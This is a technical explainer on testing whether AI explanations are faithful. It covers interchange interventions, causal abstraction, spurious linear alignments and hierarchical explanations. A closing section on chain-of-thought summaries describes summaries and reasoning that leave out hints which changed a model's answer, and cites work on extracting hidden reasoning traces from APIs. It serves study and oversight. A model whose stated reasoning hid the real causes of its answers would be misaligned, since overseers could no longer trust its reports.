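A useful schedule combines checks that need little compute, run at every checkpoint, with less frequent tests that change the input. Testing one question about one cue takes three runs of the model: one with the cue, one without it, and one to get the explanation, so 500 questions take 1,500 runs.

The set must be large enough to include a fair number of changed behaviours. If the model behaves differently on 20% of the 500 questions, 100 cases can be used to distinguish current explanations from stale ones. If 79 of those explanations match the new behaviour, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. If only 5% of the behaviours have changed, there are 25 cases, and the margin at the same match rate is about 16 points.

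| When | What to check | What to do if there is a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Record the answers to a fixed set of questions with and without each cue that matters | If a cue almost never changes the answer, add cases where it does |
| At every checkpoint | Measure explanation drift and the share of answers that have changed | If one moves without the other, run the full test early |
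| After every few checkpoints, and whenever new training material is added | Remove the cues again and compare the explanations with current behaviour, reporting separately the cases where behaviour has changed | Make new labels from the current model, or strengthen the penalty on changes in behaviour |
| After fine-tuning for a new job | Repeat the safety tests, and ask an introspection adapter about both the new model and the original | Test each reported change directly, and discount reports that the original model also gives |
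| Before release | Test the final checkpoint on fresh questions and at every level of detail that users will see | Delay the release, or withhold the explanations that fail |
| After each retraining | Label saved explanations with the version of the model that produced them, and test a sample on the new model | Generate new explanations for decisions that the new model makes |

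## Checking that short and detailed explanations agree

A short explanation of a system can be true while the detailed one behind it is false. A user who asks for more detail then gets a false explanation. The user can't tell this from the wording, because the two explanations may be consistent with each other.

Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a short explanation agrees with a detailed one. Researchers write each explanation as a causal model, which is a set of quantities with a rule for calculating each one from the others. The simpler model is a correct summary of the more detailed one if corresponding changes to both always lead to corresponding results. A neural network's calculations also form a causal model, so researchers can test an explanation against the network in the same way.

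### Adding three numbers

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the method with a network that adds three numbers from 0 to 9. The short explanation is "it returns the sum". A more detailed one is "it adds the first two numbers, then adds the third":

S = x + y
output = S + z

An interchange intervention can test the detailed explanation, which ordinary runs can't do because 1, 2 and 3 add up to 6 in any order. The researcher runs the calculation on one input, the source, and saves an intermediate value. They then run it on another input, the base, and replace the corresponding intermediate value with the saved one.

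Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6). The first two numbers of the source add up to 9, so the detailed explanation predicts an output of 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then picks a location L in the network that might hold the sum of the first two numbers, and copies its activations from the source run into the base run. The explanation passes if the network also returns 12. To pass completely, it has to satisfy

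C[S ← a′](a) = N[L ← a′](a)

for every base a and source a′. Here C is the explanation, N is the network, and the arrow means that the value of S, or the activations at L, come from the run on a′.

Another network adds the last two numbers first. It always returns the right sum, so the short explanation is true of it. After its first step, it holds the first number and the sum of the other two. The researcher could copy either value or both.

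| Copied into the run on (1, 2, 3) | From (4, 5, 6) | From (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| The first number | 9 | 9 |
| The sum of the last two | 12 | 15 |
| Both | 15 | 18 |
| *Prediction of the detailed explanation* | *12* | *12* |

With (4, 5, 6) as the source, this network can return 12 by coincidence, because the first and third numbers are both 3 higher than in the base. With (4, 5, 9), no choice gives 12, so the detailed explanation fails.

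Comparing the two explanations would not have revealed this, because adding the first two numbers and then the third does give the sum. A designer therefore has to check the short explanation against the detailed one, and the detailed one against the network. If both pairs match exactly, the short explanation is also true of the network. If each pair matches on only 90% of the same swaps, the short explanation might match the network on as few as 80% of them.

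### Reading a success rate

Explanations of real networks rarely pass every swap, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the prediction. This number means little without a baseline. On random digits, the adding network's output still matches the wrong explanation's prediction in 6.7% of swaps that copy the sum of the last two numbers and in 10% of swaps that copy the first number. In a task with two equally common answers, guessing would match half the time.

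Swaps that should change nothing also inflate the rate. Suppose an explanation predicts that the output will stay the same in 80 of 100 swaps. Copying activations that have no influence would then score 80%. Researchers should separately report the other 20 swaps, which test whether the activations change the output as predicted.

An average success rate also doesn't show which inputs an explanation holds for. Suppose 1,000 inputs fall into two groups of 500, and swaps succeed within each group but fail between groups. The success rate is 50%, even though the explanation works perfectly within each group. Failures scattered at random could also give 50%, with no large set of inputs on which the explanation holds.

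Geiger and colleagues (2021) dealt with this by looking for the largest set of inputs in which every swap succeeded, including at least one that should change the output. They studied two networks that judged the logical relation between pairs of sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The one based on BERT, a pretrained language model, was right 88% of the time, and the other, an older design called an LSTM, was right 46% of the time.

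The detailed explanation was a tree of steps that first compares matching words, then matching phrases, then whole sentences. For each step, the researchers took 1,000 examples the network had answered correctly and tried all million ordered pairs of these examples at many locations in the network. For almost every step, they found a substantial set of examples on which the BERT network behaved as the tree predicted, but the sets for the LSTM were much smaller. These results are best cases because the researchers searched many locations and kept the largest set. The explanation may be wrong for inputs outside that set.

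The experiment also shows why finding information in a network isn't enough to establish how the network uses it. Small classifiers trained on the BERT network's activations could identify the relation between two phrases at nearly every location, but swaps at only a few of those locations affected the answer in the predicted way.

### What a summary leaves out

In the general definition, given by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, each quantity in the simple model H corresponds to its own group of quantities in the detailed model L. H is a correct summary if

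τ(Solve(Lᵢ)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

Here i is a change to the detailed model, and ω(i) is the corresponding change to the simple one. Solve computes all of a model's values, and τ translates detailed values into simple ones. Changing the detailed model and then translating its values must give the same result as making the corresponding change to the simple model.

The paper proves that any simplification of this kind combines three operations: dropping quantities, merging several quantities into one, and merging several values of a quantity into one. One of its examples is a small network that returns the larger of two positive numbers:

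Y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
Y₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
Y₃ = x₁ + x₂
output = ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃)

For the input (7, 3), Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ are 4, 0 and 10, and the output is 7. The paper simplifies the network by dropping Y₃, merging Y₁ and Y₂, and reducing the merged values to a yes or no for whether the first number is at least as large as the second. The resulting explanation is that the network checks which number is larger and returns it.

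Geiger and colleagues present this as a correct abstraction, but it fails an interchange intervention. The answer to the yes-or-no question is "yes" for both (7, 3) and (9, 1), so under the explanation, copying the answer from (9, 1) into a run on (7, 3) should leave the output at 7. But copying the network's values from (9, 1), Y₁ = 8 and Y₂ = 0, gives ½(8 + 0 + 10) = 9. The yes-or-no explanation omits the size of the gap between the numbers, which the network uses. "It adds the gap to the total and halves the result" is just as short and passes the test.

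Too much detail can mislead as well. The paper borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo about a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying it pecked because the target was crimson suggests it would have ignored a scarlet one. Saying it pecked because the target was red is less specific but gives a better idea of what the bird will peck at next.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

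A network may spread one quantity over many neurons, so copying a few neurons might miss it. Researchers use an alignment map, a reversible transformation that rewrites the activations in new coordinates. They swap one or more coordinates and convert the result back into activations. In distributed alignment search, training adjusts the map so that the swaps give the predicted outputs as often as possible.

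Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that a map of unlimited complexity can perfectly match almost any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can still lead to every possible output.

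The first assumption fails for the adding network. It stores 4 and 14 for both (4, 5, 9) and (4, 9, 5), but the detailed explanation predicts 12 for one source and 16 for the other. No map can recover that difference from identical stored values. Language models seem to discard much less information, which makes them more vulnerable to the objection.

In the experiments, a model given a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear and then picks one. With a complex map, it matched language models with random weights in 100% of swaps. It also matched trained models that were too small to have learned the task, though less closely. An untrained model can't be carrying out this algorithm in any useful sense, so the map must have supplied the missing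 computation.

One reply is to keep the map simple, for example by making it linear. In the largest model tested (410 million parameters), a linear map succeeded only as the model learned the task. This makes linear maps look trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues could not give a formal reason for preferring them. Some networks store information in non-linear ways that a linear map would miss, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

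A better reply is to test the map on new examples. The theorem establishes that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited examples. The complex map failed when the test sentences used names absent from training. Sutter and colleagues compare the perfect match in their proof to extreme overfitting, where a method memorises its examples instead of finding a pattern.

Philosophers faced a similar problem long before neural networks became common. If any mapping between physical states and steps of a program is allowed, far too many objects count as running the program. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that we can best decide which mappings to allow by also studying generalisation and prediction. For a designer, this means judging an explanation by how well it predicts the effects of swaps on inputs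 unlike those used to find the mapping. It also helps to repeat the search on a network with random weights. If the explanation does as well there, its success on the trained network is no evidence that it is correct.

### False matches with simple maps

Even a linear map can create a connection that the network doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records the gender of a sentence's subject, with −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine. Nothing later in the model uses this neuron. In this example, another neuron controls the verb, with negative values leading to "is" and positive values to "are". Its value is −0.5 for both "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter", since both subjects are singular.

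A rotation by 45 degrees combines the two neurons into one coordinate. Copying this coordinate from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence adds 1 to both neurons. The verb neuron rises from −0.5 to 0.5, and the model outputs "are". The swap makes gender appear to control whether the verb is plural.

Checking ordinary outputs would expose this rule, because the model still writes "is" after "the woman next to the counter". A false intermediate step would be harder to catch in an explanation that predicts the ordinary outputs correctly. Using linear maps, Sutter and colleagues found such false matches in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that a faithful explanation must match the network under intervention, but that a match doesn't prove the explanation is faithful. Another check is to change the supposed cause in the input and see whether the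 part of the network that controls the output changes. Here, changing "man" to "woman" would leave the verb neuron at −0.5.

Engineers can also train a network to match a chosen explanation. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses interchange interventions, which swap internal values between runs on different inputs, and penalises the network during training when its output differs from the explanation's prediction. *CAuSE* (2025), which explains classifiers in ordinary language, similarly penalises the KL divergence between two models' outputs after matching swaps. Because this penalty compares only outputs, the wording of the explanations must be tested separately.

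### Systems with nested explanations

Some systems organise their explanations into levels from the start. A network with a hierarchy of concepts might first classify a photograph as showing a bird and then classify the bird as a robin. If it assigns a probability of 0.9 to "bird" and a probability of 0.6 to "robin" given that the photograph shows a bird, the overall probability of a robin is 0.54. Someone who sees only the 0.9 for "bird" can't tell that the species is much less certain.

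Multiplying the probabilities keeps the levels consistent, because "robin" can never get a higher probability than "bird". A network that predicts the levels separately could output 0.3 for "bird" and 0.8 for "robin", which can't both be right.

Prototype networks, which compare an input with stored examples, can give short and detailed explanations that contradict each other. Suppose a photograph is at distance 2 from a stored robin, 8 from a stored penguin and 4 from a stored dog. The detailed explanation is "robin", because the robin is the closest example. If the short explanation uses the average distance to each kind of animal, it is "dog", because birds average 5 and dogs 4. Using the nearest example at both levels would prevent the contradiction, though the short explanation would still omit the distance to the penguin.

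A user may want to choose how specific the descriptions of a network's internal parts are. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) built a system that describes single neurons in image networks with phrases such as "(cat and white) or dog". The user supplies lists of concepts, such as one of whole objects and another of colours or parts. A second model marks where each concept appears in a set of images. The system then searches for the combination of concepts whose marked areas best overlap the areas where the neuron is active.

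The measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area that the neuron and the description share divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose a neuron is active on 100 pixels. The description "cat" covers 80 pixels, and the neuron is active on 60 of them, while "animal" covers 400 pixels, and the neuron is active on 70 of them.

| Description | Active pixels it covers | Share of its own area that is active | Overlap score |
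|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 60% | 75% | 60/120 = 0.50 |
| Animal | 70% | 17.5% | 70/430 = 0.16 |

The broader word, "animal", covers slightly more of the neuron's activity, but it also covers a large area where the neuron is inactive. A user who saw only that word would expect the neuron to respond to horses and birds.

Real descriptions fit much less well than "cat" does in this example. La Rosa and Gilpin tested 512 neurons in a network that classifies scenes, using up to three concepts in each description. For the strongest activations, the average overlap score was 0.079, compared with 0.070 for descriptions based on images labelled by people. The descriptions covered only about 21% of those activations. Like Li and colleagues' feature descriptions, they leave out the neuron's effect on the answer.

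An attribution graph is a much more detailed explanation. It represents one output as a network of features connected by arrows, each labeled with the strength of the effect. Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs to find the lookup table that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses in addition. A full graph has too many features to read, so researchers combine those that seem to do the same job into a single node.

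Grouping can hide effects that cancel out. Suppose one feature in a group raises the score of an answer by 5 and another lowers it by 4. The group's arrow shows only +1, so the group looks less important than a single feature with an effect of +2, even though removing the first feature alone would lower the score by 5. Before relying on the grouped graph, a researcher can replace the whole group's activations with those from another input and check whether the output changes as the simpler graph predicts. They can then repeat the test on individual members to see whether they have the same effect.

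A designer can test a system's explanations at several levels of detail by making a single change to the input. In the pneumonia case, removing asthma from the patient's record tests the short explanation, "low risk because she has asthma". Suppose the detailed explanation adds that asthma lowered her predicted risk of dying from 10% to 4%. If the prediction rises only to 5% without asthma, the short explanation passes, but the detailed one fails because it overstates the effect of asthma.

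### Summaries of reasoning

People probably encounter nested explanations most often as summaries of a language model's chain of thought. Anthropic and OpenAI return these summaries through their APIs instead of the full text, and the model that writes them is typically cheaper and less capable than the one that did the reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that the hidden reasoning of Claude models is about five times as long as the summary, and that one summary of a mathematical solution described only how to format the answer.

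A summary has to be shorter than the original, so the difference in length is not a fault in itself. The formatting example is more worrying because it left out all the mathematics, but it came from a search for problem cases, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

*R3* (2025), a project on models that grade other models' answers, used GPT-4.1 mini to shorten long reasoning texts for use as training data. People rated how well the summaries covered the original reasoning on a scale from 1 to 3. Individual raters' averages ranged from 2.6 to 3.0.

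Those averages can hide serious omissions. The lowest, 2.6, had a spread of 0.8. If that is a standard deviation, roughly a fifth of the ratings must have been 1, the score for a summary that omits key reasoning or introduces incorrect logic. The rater who gave an average of 3.0 had no complaints, so the raters may also have disagreed about what counted as key. These summaries were not written for users of a product, and "faithfulness" in this study meant only agreement with the written reasoning.

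A chain of thought can leave out causes of a model's answer, and a summary of it can leave out more. Suppose a hint changes a model's answer in 100 cases, the full chain of thought mentions the hint in 60 of them, and the summary mentions it in 45 of those 60. The summary keeps 75% of the mentions, but users learn about the hint in only 45% of cases. In Young's keyword search, the drop between reasoning and final answers was even larger.

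Outsiders who see only the summary can measure the 45%, but they can't tell which model left out the rest. The developer can find out by checking both the full text and the summary for the hints. The developer can also edit a step in the reasoning and then summarise the edited version. If the edit changes the answer, a summary that claims to explain the answer should change too. If the summary stays the same, it has left out a step that the answer depended on, and a reader couldn't tell.
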